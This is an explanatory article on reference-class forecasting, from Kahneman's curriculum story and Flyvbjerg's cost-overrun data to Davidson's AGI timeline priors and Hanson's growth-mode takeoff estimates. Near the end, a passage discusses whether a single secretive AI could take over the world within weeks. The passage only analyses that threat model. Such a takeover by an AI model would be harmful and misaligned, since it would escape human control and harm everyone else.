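# Kahneman's Curriculum Story and Reference-Class Forecasting of AI Timelines

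## The curriculum project and the outside view

In reference-class forecasting, a forecaster picks a set of similar past cases, finds out how they ended, and uses that record to predict how a new project or event will turn out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea in the 1970s. Kahneman later explained it with a story about a school curriculum that his own team expected to finish in about two years. Railway and road planners now use the method to correct their budgets. Forecasters also apply it to artificial intelligence, to estimate when machines will match people at most mental work and how fast the world will change once they do. This use has critics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has made the fullest case that no set of past cases fits.

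### The Friday meeting

The story dates from 1976. Kahneman had convinced officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgement and decision making, and had put together a team to design it and write the textbook. The team included several experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, dean of the School of Education at the Hebrew University and an expert on curricula. They met every Friday afternoon. After about a year they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and taught a few trial lessons. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recalls that everybody thought the work was going well.

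One Friday, while the group was discussing how to estimate uncertain quantities, Kahneman asked each member to write down privately how long the team would need to submit a finished draft to the ministry. Collecting private estimates before any discussion was a technique they planned to teach. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months.

Kahneman then asked Fox whether he knew of other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing. Fox knew of quite a few, since this was the era of the "new math" and other teaching reforms, and he knew the history of several in some detail. Kahneman asked how much longer those teams had needed from the stage their own team had reached. After a silence, Fox said that many had never finished, and when pressed for a figure, he estimated about 40%. Of the teams that did finish, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman,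 hoping their own team was better than the others, asked how it compared, and Fox said it was a little below average.

Fox's estimate had agreed with everyone else's. He already knew about the other teams but had not connected them with his forecast until somebody asked about them.

After a few minutes of aimless talk, the team went back to work and finished the textbook eight years later. By then Kahneman had left both the team and Israel, and the ministry's enthusiasm had faded. Nobody ever used the textbook.

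Kahneman told this story in print more than once, and the details differ a little. He published an earlier version with Dan Lovallo, a scholar of business strategy, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). That version identifies Fox only as a "distinguished expert", omits the fate of the textbook, and gives the forecast implied by Fox's answer as "an even chance of failure", with seven to ten years in case of success. Fox had said 40%, the figure used in the 2011 version. Perhaps Kahneman and Lovallo rounded up because Fox had also placed the team below average. In the 2011 version, Kahneman writes that nobody would have agreed to six more years of work, although the shortest time Fox had mentioned was seven.

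The accounts differ more on why the team ignored what it had heard. In the 1993 account, the reason was embarrassment. The facts were too demoralising to face, and nobody was willing to conclude that the project should end. In the full chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes something closer to disbelief. The members "knew" that Fox's figures were more plausible than their own, but they could see a sensible plan and steady progress, and they could not imagine what would take seven years. He calls their decision to continue "irrational perseverance". If disbelief was the cause, giving planners the statistics will often not be enough, because they can accept the numbers and still plan as before.

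The episode is weak evidence. The record of past teams came from one man's memory, on the spot. He knew only "several" teams in detail, so 40% could mean two out of five. Kahneman conceded that this informal survey fell short of scientific standards. He also called the forecast's accuracy "surely a fluke" that should not count in the method's favour, and wrote that the argument for the method has to rest on general grounds.

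### Inside view and outside view

In their secret estimates, the team members took what Kahneman and Tversky later called the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the plan, obstacles and progress of the case at hand. They knew how many chapters they had to write and how long the first two had taken, and they extrapolated. The more cautious among them probably added a few months. But the early chapters were the easy ones, and the team's commitment was probably at its peak. The team then faced divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies that no one could have put in a schedule.

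Kahneman was asking Fox for the *outside view*, a forecast that sets aside the details of the case and starts from the results of similar past cases. Those past cases are the *reference class*, which here was teams that had tried to write a curriculum from scratch and had got about as far as this one. A *baseline prediction* is the forecast someone would make about a case knowing only the class it belongs to. Kahneman's example is guessing the height of a woman who lives in New York City. The best first guess is the average for women there, and a forecaster who then learns that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team will raise it. For the curriculum, the baseline was a 40% chance of failure and, if the team did finish, a total of seven to ten years. Fox's ranking of the team made the outlook slightly worse.

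Soon after the meeting, Kahneman and Tversky described the *planning fallacy* in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that they published in 1979. People tend to underestimate the time, cost and risk of their own projects, even when they know that similar projects overran. Kahneman and Tversky traced this to what they then called the "internal approach". A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs can be high. With twenty independent mishaps at 5% each, it is 64%. People don't intuitively combine small risks in this way, and when planners allow for slippage, their estimates tend to stay too close to the original figure.

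Their "external approach" avoids the difficulty because the forecaster does not have to guess what will go wrong. Earlier projects also had strikes and bad weather, and their completion times already include the delays. By 1993 Kahneman was writing about inside and outside views, and in 2003 he and Lovallo presented the idea to executives in "Delusions of Success", a *Harvard Business Review* article.

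### The method in five steps

The five-step procedure in Lovallo and Kahneman's article closely follows the 1977 report. *The outside view*, an online textbook chapter, quotes the procedure in full.

The forecaster begins by choosing a reference class broad enough for its statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for its cases to be comparable. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of forecasting a new book's sales. Other books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Hard-cover novels in general are plentiful but too varied. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.

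The obvious reference class can also be the wrong one. A manager planning an olefin plant (olefins are raw materials for plastics) with a new kind of process will think first of existing olefin plants. Lovallo and Kahneman suggest looking at other chemical plants built around new processes, because novelty may affect the result more than the product does. When cases seem too different to compare, it can help to use a different quantity. For example, a forecaster can compare percentage overruns across development projects in different industries, even though comparing their costs wouldn't be useful.

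The next step is to establish the distribution of outcomes in the class, including the average, the extremes and any clusters. Fox recalled that four teams in ten never finished and that the others took between seven and ten years. He gave no average, so this report uses the midpoint, eight and a half years.

In the third step, the forecaster guesses where the new case falls on that distribution. Fox's "below average, but not by much" might translate into a forecast of nine years.

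How much weight to give a guess depends on how well such guesses predict results. The forecaster therefore estimates the correlation between guesses and results, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). If there are records of past predictions, the forecaster can calculate the correlation from those. If not, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could tell which of two cases will do better. For example, if a publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, the correlation is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

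The last step pulls the guess toward the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (guess − class average)

Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. If the correlation between the publisher's predictions and actual sales is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. If the correlation is zero, the forecast should be 4,000 for every book of that kind.

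The 2003 article gets this calculation wrong. In its example, a studio executive expects a film to earn $95 million, the reference class averages $40 million, and the correlation is again 0.6. Lovallo and Kahneman arrive at $62 million, but the 1977 rule gives $73 million. They moved the guess 60% of the way to the average instead of keeping 60% of the gap. Their formula would move a perfect forecaster's guess all the way to the average and leave a useless forecaster's guess unchanged, which is the reverse of what their text recommends.

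The correction hardly changes the curriculum team's forecast if the starting guess is Fox's. Pulling nine years toward eight and a half gives 8.8 years with a correlation of 0.6 and 8.6 with a correlation of 0.2. The correction matters much more for the team's own guess of two years. A correlation of 0.6 gives 4.6 years, faster than any finished project Fox could recall, and a correlation of 0.2 gives 7.2. Nobody had a record that would justify the higher correlation. The two-year guess was also never a position on the distribution, which the third step requires. These figures all assume that the team finishes. The full forecast is a 40% or slightly higher chance of failure, and otherwise completion in somewhat under nine years.

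Kahneman and Tversky wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, and they acknowledged that some questions, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have little or no record of similar cases.

### What the experiments and the construction data show

Psychologists have since documented the planning fallacy in projects as small as a term's work. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted. When told to suppose that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, they predicted 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half met even that date. The averages understate how late the students were, because the researchers had to leave out four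 who still had not finished two semesters later.

The predictions were still informative. They correlated with the real completion times at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer tended to take longer. But the students underestimated their times by about three weeks on average, and the correction formula would not have removed this bias. If a student guesses 34 days, adjusting her guess toward the true average of 55.5 days with a correlation of 0.77 gives only 39 days. A forecaster who compares this student with the others and finds her typical will predict 55.5 days.

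In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues told some participants to connect their past experience with the forecast they were making, and the optimistic bias disappeared. Having the experience was not enough by itself. People who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how the work would go, and when they recalled earlier delays, they tended to attribute them to temporary, external causes. Observers who predicted when somebody else would finish made more use of the past, but they expected the work to take longer than it did, so an outsider's forecast can also be biased.

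Planning in more detail does not seem to help. In his essay *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes another of Buehler's experiments, in which one group of people wrote out where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people without such a plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. He also reports on Japanese students who expected to complete an essay ten days ahead of the deadline and completed it one day ahead. When asked, they said they usually finished one day ahead. Yudkowsky recommends the outside view for work "broadly similar" to earlier work, a condition that ventures without precedent do not meet. He also doubts that it can help with a project as large as Denver's airport, which opened 16 months late.

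The method nevertheless caught on in large construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies very large projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's procedure into a working tool and described its first practical use, in transport planning, in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). His *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) uses a larger dataset to compare what 2,062 investment projects cost and delivered with the estimates at the final decision to build, adjusted for inflation.

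| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Actual cost ÷ estimated cost | Actual benefit ÷ estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 869 | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| Bridges | 49 | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Tunnels | 48 | 1.36 | 0.81 |
| Rail | 264 | 1.40 | 0.66 |

The average rail project cost 40% more than its promoters estimated and delivered two-thirds of the benefit they estimated. Dams had the largest overruns, costing nearly twice their estimates on average. An earlier catalogue by Flyvbjerg put the average overruns at 44% for rail, 33% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, so the class averages have stayed fairly steady as more cases were added.

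A planner can turn such figures into an *uplift*, a percentage added to the budget before approval. For a typical railway, that would be about 40%. Adding only the average overrun is risky, though, because overruns vary so much. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of 44 urban rail projects in which the average overrun was 45% and a quarter of the projects overran by at least 60%. A city willing to accept a one-in-four chance of exceeding its budget should therefore add 60%. Decision makers on the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail line have used Flyvbjerg's data to adjust cost estimates.

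Projects that use new technology do even worse. The RAND Corporation examined 44 pioneering chemical plants, owned by firms such as 3M and Texaco, and found that construction had cost more than twice the initial estimates. A year after start-up, about half of the plants were producing less than 75% of their intended output. These results support Lovallo and Kahneman's advice to the manager with the olefin plant.

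There is less evidence on how accurate reference-class forecasts are than on how far plans overrun. *The outside view* describes a 2012 study by Lovallo and colleagues of investment decisions in private equity, the business of buying stakes in companies that are not traded on a stock exchange. In that study, an outside view did better than reasoning from a few analogies that the decision maker happened to know. Those analogies were a cruder use of past cases rather than a detailed plan, so the result does not settle the comparison in Kahneman's meeting, between a forecast based on a plan and one based on past cases. Buehler's experiment comes closer to testing that comparison, but on a much smaller scale.

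### Honest error or deception

Flyvbjerg accepted that forecasts are too optimistic but not that psychology explains it. When *Harvard Business Review* invited him to comment on "Delusions of Success", he objected that Lovallo and Kahneman had underrated "the deliberate 'cooking' of forecasts to get ventures started", which he called the Machiavelli factor. Promoters compete for money, and the project that looks cheapest on paper tends to win it. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why his profession's cost estimates always came out low. The engineer replied, "If we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

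Flyvbjerg also argued that the overruns had gone on for so long that they looked intentional, since experts who make honest mistakes ought to learn from them and from other people's. Lovallo and Kahneman replied in print that the assumption that experts learn in this way "can be challenged on a number of grounds". Fox, for example, knew how other curriculum teams had fared and still wrote down about two years, as everyone else did.

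Deception cannot be the whole explanation. Buehler's students had no funder to impress, and Kahneman's colleagues wrote their estimates in secret. Kahneman and Tversky had noted in 1977 that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. A new subway line, by contrast, puts billions of dollars and political careers at stake. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman continued the argument in private, and Kahneman interviewed officials who plan infrastructure around New York. They eventually agreed that both causes operate, and that deception matters more as the money and political pressure grow. Lovallo joined Flyvbjerg on the 2009 paper, which treats the two explanations together. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman wrote that errors in a first budget "are not always innocent".

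A record of past overruns corrects a low estimate whether it is low by mistake or on purpose. A planner who underestimates by mistake has good reason to welcome the correction, but one who does it to get the project approved has a motive to avoid the record or pick a reference class that makes the plan look better. To deal with deliberate underestimates, Flyvbjerg and colleagues turn to measures that expose forecasts to scrutiny and hold forecasters accountable.

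## Reference classes for when advanced AI will arrive

Nobody has yet built a machine that matches people at nearly all mental work, so a forecaster can't look up how long earlier ones took, the way a railway planner can look up what 264 earlier rail projects cost. The forecaster has to use records of something else, such as other hard technologies or earlier predictions about AI.

The fullest attempt to use reference classes to forecast when advanced AI will arrive is *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published in 2021 by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, usually given as a probability for each year. Davidson's milestone was *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task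 as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI. Once a year this person hears how many researchers and how much computing power the field is using, and whether AGI exists yet. They hear nothing about how AI works or how good it has become. Davidson asked what chance this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. The answer is an outside view, and he meant it as a starting point that could be raised or lowered using evidence about actual AI systems.

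### Laplace's rule and the first year

The simplest answer comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose we know only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace put the chance that it will rise tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2). More generally, after s successes in N trials, his *rule of succession* puts the next trial's chance of success at (s + 1)/(N + 2). The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

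If each year of AI research is a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021, a 1/67 chance in 2022 if it doesn't arrive in 2021, and so on. The total chance over the sixteen years from 2021 to the end of 2036 is 20%.

Laplace's rule gives implausible forecasts for the early years. Before any failures, it gives a 1/2 chance of success on the next trial, so a forecaster using it in 1956 with one-year trials would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research almost never goes that fast. The rule assumes complete ignorance, but people in 1956 already knew that hard research takes a long time. The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. If each trial is a month, the ten-year chance rises to 99%.

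Davidson therefore replaced the 1/2 with a number taken from history. He called it the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of trying. A second setting, the number of *virtual successes*, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. At his preferred setting of one, a first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to 1/150 after fifty failed years. A setting of 10 would lower it only to 1/105, and a setting of 0.1 would lower it to 1/600, which he thought was far too strong a reaction to fifty years of failure.

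With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/X and n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(X + n). To get the chance of success over several years, multiply the chances that each year fails and subtract the result from one. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

chance of success in the next m years = m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. With n = 64 and m = 16, it gives a probability of 16/81, or 20%. If X is 300, the probability is 16/379, or 4%. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means believing in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

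### Four classes and their bounds

Davidson used four reference classes to arrive at 1/300. He gave the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Such fields have often succeeded within decades. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but they had built an atomic bomb by 1945 and a nuclear power plant by 1951. The full report lists eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. In the summary Open Philanthropy published alongside it, Davidson concludes that AGI deserved at least a 5% chance in its first fifty years, or a first-trial probability of at least about 1/1000.

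That list contains only successes. Fox could estimate how many curriculum teams never finished, but Davidson had no count of the fields in which researchers pursued an ambitious goal and gave up. He acknowledged this selection bias and tried to allow for it. In the full report, the values he took from this one class range from a floor of 1/3000 to an "optimistic" 1/50.

The next class suggests a lower chance. AGI would transform work and society, and very few inventions have done that. Davidson counted two such changes, the Neolithic Revolution (the start of farming) and the Industrial Revolution. Two in ten thousand years would make the yearly chance tiny, but he assumed that a transformation is more likely in years when technology advances faster, as it does now. On that assumption, the chance of a transformation in 1957 was between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one possible transformation,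 so its chance should be no higher. He set the upper limit for AGI at 1/100 in the summary and 1/130 in the full report.

Other technologies that scientists are now pursuing provide a check on the method, because if AGI gets a decent probability on the grounds that a research field is aiming at it, they should too. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about the work, suggested examples including mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson supposed that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020. Anyone who expects an average of fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive per decade should keep the first-trial probability below 1/100.

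The last class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data. AI Impacts, a research group, studied how long these conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has roughly a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI, and gave this class the least weight.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Weight |
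|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a field is trying to build | at least 1/1000 | at least 1% | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | Some |
| Other technologies that scientists are pursuing | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% | Least |

Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best estimate. He used reference classes much more loosely than Flyvbjerg did. His classes mostly give a floor or a ceiling instead of an average, and he used his own judgement to choose a point between them. He wrote that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

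The starting date has only a modest effect on the estimate if years are weighted by technological progress. People have tried to save themselves work since ancient times, so perhaps the failures should be counted from 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally cuts the 4% to 0.2%, but a year in the Bronze Age saw far less technological progress than a year now. When Davidson weighted the years by progress, using three different measures, the period before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years of trying, and the chance by 2036 was about 3%.

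### Counting researchers and computing power

The calculation so far counts every year since 1956 equally, although the field has grown enormously. Davidson next counted research effort instead. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4% a year. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a later copy of the summary, traces this figure to US data for 1930 to 2014. Davidson counted each 4% increase in AI researchers as one trial. The number of AI papers had been growing by 11% a year, which gives 2.75 trials a year (the summary misprints this as 3.75). The 64 past years then count as 176 failed trials and the 16 future years as 44 new trials, so the formula gives 44/519, or about 8%.

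Using percentages builds in diminishing returns, because going from 100 researcher-years to 200 counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If every researcher-year were a separate trial, the model would concentrate its probability in a few particular decades, and Davidson thought nobody knew enough about the difficulty of AGI to justify that.

Measuring trials by computing power raises the estimate further. Drawing on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, Davidson assumed that 1% more researchers help about as much as 5% more computation, so he defined a trial as a 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. He also tried two benchmarks from biology. Under one, AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time developers use as much computation on a single system as a human brain performs in its first thirty years. The other uses the far larger amount that went into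 the brain's evolution. He assumed that spending on computation would reach $1 billion by 2036 while its price fell a hundredfold. His central estimate for this approach was 15%, partly because some versions count failures only from when brain-scale computation became affordable.

To combine all this, he gave 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting (years, researchers and computation) and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of each version according to the probability it had given to AGI by 2020, which sharply lowers the weight of optimistic versions. Under Laplace's rule, 64 straight failures had only a 1 in 65 chance, so somebody who began with 80% on that rule and 20% on AGI being impossible would be more than 90% sure by 2020 that it was impossible.

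Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less favourable inputs lower the 2036 estimate to 1%, and more favourable ones, including $100 billion of spending on computation, raise it to 18%. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition.

### The same forecast from the end of 2026

If AGI in Davidson's sense has not arrived by the end of 2026, six of the sixteen years will have passed, and the calendar-year version will have had 70 failed trials, with ten years left. By this reference's calculation, the chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. If the first-trial probability were 1/100 instead of 1/300, the chance would be 5.6%, and if it were 1/1000, the chance would be 0.9%.

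Nearly all of that drop comes from the shorter period. The chance for a single year barely changes, from 1 in 364 for 2021 to 1 in 370 for 2027. Oddly, progress in AI doesn't affect the estimate. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know that. In the calendar-year version, a year counts as one failure whether progress was rapid or absent. The versions based on researchers and computation would reflect a boom in effort, but not its results.

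Open Philanthropy's summary lists this as a weakness and says that, for some people, progress in AI is the most important evidence. In 2021 Davidson expected that evidence to lower the near-term figures, because the best systems were clearly far from AGI. He found that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 would roughly halve his 8% estimate. The systems of 2026 give much less reason to lower the figures.

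### The reviewers' objections

The model treats research as a series of independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. But real research builds on itself, and a field may have no chance of success in its first years. Davidson gave three answers to this objection in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. First, one can start counting later, say in 1966. Second, one can model AGI as several parts that researchers must complete, perhaps in a fixed order. When he did this, the yearly chance started much lower but came within a factor of two of the simple model's after a few decades. Third, he argued that the results depend far more on the inputs than on the mathematical form.

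One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2022, denied that a "first trial" is clear-cut and has a sensible probability, and called the idea "useless".

Davidson's second answer works only for a forecaster who has no idea how many parts remain. Using Laplace's rule, he puts the chance of advanced AI by 2036 at 20% if one part is missing, but at 0.8% if three independent parts are still missing after 64 years of effort on each. Anyone who thinks they can tell how many parts are missing will get more from that knowledge than from the reference classes.

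Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but said he would not bet money on its conclusions. He objected that a single probability cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from one we know nothing about. He also expected that the report had missed things nobody had thought of, such as a government hostile to AI research or a country attacking a rival to stop it getting AGI first. He wanted a set of weighted probabilities and a decision rule that guards against serious regret.

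Davidson agreed that his results were one perspective among several, and said he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis. He also gave an example where Halpern's approach would change a decision. Suppose four equally credible forecasts put AGI far away and a fifth puts it near. Funding safety research might then look wasteful on average, but a planner who wants to avoid the worst regret would still fund it.

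The economist Robin Hanson criticized the presentation of Davidson's draft. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with the difficulty of papers whose key assumptions are scattered through the text. Hanson also had lower expectations than Davidson. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

A footnote in the original version on the Open Philanthropy website lists other reference classes that reviewers proposed. One is wild ancient ambitions, such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. Another is based on the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. Davidson did not know what numbers these classes would give. Alchemy would presumably give a very low number. There is no agreed test for whether AGI belongs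 with alchemy or with the atomic bomb.

### How earlier forecasts of AI have fared

Another possible reference class is past predictions of AI. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that they most often put it 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

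The AGI predictions that have come due so far are a biased sample, because until AGI arrives, a predicted date can be shown wrong only by being too early. A prediction of 1990 failed decades ago, but a prediction of 2090 can't be shown wrong yet, even if AGI turns out to arrive next year. The failed predictions therefore don't by themselves establish that AI is always twenty years away or that forecasters expect it too soon.

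Forecasts about narrower achievements can miss in both directions, and the best recent test comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", who had done well in earlier forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how they explained their judgements and argued with one another for four months. They could use any evidence they liked, including the state of AI at the time, so these were not pure reference-class forecasts.

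By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
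| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the generalists by a wider margin. They were not pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and superforecasters expected machines to capture about thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

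Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which is a crude inside view. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the rule did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The four AI results are a small sample, and all come from tests, which AI may master long before it can do most jobs.

Heads of AI labs have sometimes erred in the opposite direction. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, by his own account, this was true of many teams at Anthropic but not of the software industry as a whole.

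On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast in 2020 put AGI about fifty years away. By the end of 2024, forecasters there gave even odds of AGI by 2031. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Davidson's calendar-year formula, run from the start of 2021, gives a 2.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2030.

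## Reference classes for how fast AI will change the world

Forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether the world will then change over weeks or decades. They call this period *takeoff*, when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or sharply speeds up economic growth. Nobody has a record of earlier takeoffs, so forecasters again have to use records of something else. Robin Hanson used the growth of the human economy over the past two million years.

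### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000) uses 54 estimates of *world product*, the value of everything people produce in a year. Most of them came from the economic historian Brad DeLong. DeLong inferred production from population for the long period before anyone kept statistics, because consumption per head hardly changed during it. Hanson relied on only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

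Hanson saw a few *growth modes* in this record. Each was a long period in which the economy doubled at roughly constant intervals, and each gave way to a much faster one.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Halvings of the previous doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 |
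| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 |

The first row tracks the size of the largest animal brains, not world product. Hanson included it because brain growth led up to humans.

Hanson then assumed that the next speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Halving it 7.2 times divides it by 2^7.2, or about 147, which gives 2.2 weeks. Halving it 7.3 times gives 2.1 weeks, and 7.9 times gives 1.4 weeks. Hanson reports 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3, presumably because he used unrounded figures.

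The same reasoning gives a rough date for the next growth mode. World product doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. By 2000 it had doubled more than nine times under industry, so by that comparison the next mode is overdue. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive around 2072.

None of this arithmetic involves AI. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson explained why AI is the most likely cause of a speed-up. An invention that transforms one sector can't speed up the whole economy much, because each sector is only a small part of it. An invention that replaces human labour could, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Factories could turn out machine workers far faster than people can raise and train children, and the cost of computing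 has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. Hanson expected these workers to be software copies of scanned human brains.

### Two weeks or four years

Hanson's two-week figure depends heavily on the equation he chose. It comes from a model with three modes and a formula that lets each changeover be sudden or gradual. He also tried adding exponential curves together, which required four modes: hunting, farming, an unnamed mode that doubled every 58 years from about 1730, and an industrial mode that doubled every 15 years from about 1903. The two models have the same number of adjustable parameters and almost the same average error, at 1.7% and 1.8%. But the second model splits the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups, and its forecasts for the next doubling time are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.

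Hanson preferred the first model and called its result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The estimate is precise only because there were just three earlier speed-ups, and they happen to be similar in size under one of the two models. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) had given a range of one month to four years.

The 6.3-year doubling time is also odd, because the world economy has never doubled that fast. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years. His preferred model treats industry as a mode that is still taking over, so growth should have kept speeding up after 2000. His formula gives a world product 2.7 times as large by 2019. The actual figure was about two, according to the data series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The four-curve model overshoots less, giving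 2.4.

Hanson had run a similar check himself, using only data up to 1900. The four-curve model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model, which produced the two-week figure, predicted 22-fold, so it did worse in this test too.

The magazine article's estimate of the next doubling time, a week to a month, also doesn't follow from its own figures. The article says that earlier transitions sped up growth by 60 to 250 times and that the economy now doubles in 15 years. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Starting from 6.3 years would give roughly a week to a month.

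### Whether one AI could take over

In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 blog post, Hanson used the same transitions to ask who would benefit. Some people feared that a single AI "in some basement" could become powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. Hanson answered that early adopters gained from each transition, but less each time, and he suggested three reasons.

One reason is that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so a group with a head start has less time to multiply before others catch up. Another is that people have become better at sharing information. When a useful change could pass only from parent to child, it spread because its carriers displaced everyone else, but now others can copy it. The last is that economies now depend more on one another. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of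 Western Europe, although Western Europe gained a good deal relative to outsiders. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality.

He conceded that the first reason depends on how long a generation lasts. Software can copy itself in minutes, so even a two-week doubling would span a great many generations, and the trend would reverse. The other two reasons assume that the leader shares knowledge and needs trading partners. A commenter on the post pointed out that farming methods and machines are hard to keep secret, whereas an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server. An AI company that sells its services and buys its chips from others fits Hanson's account much better than a secret project does.

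### When the cause of a trend changes

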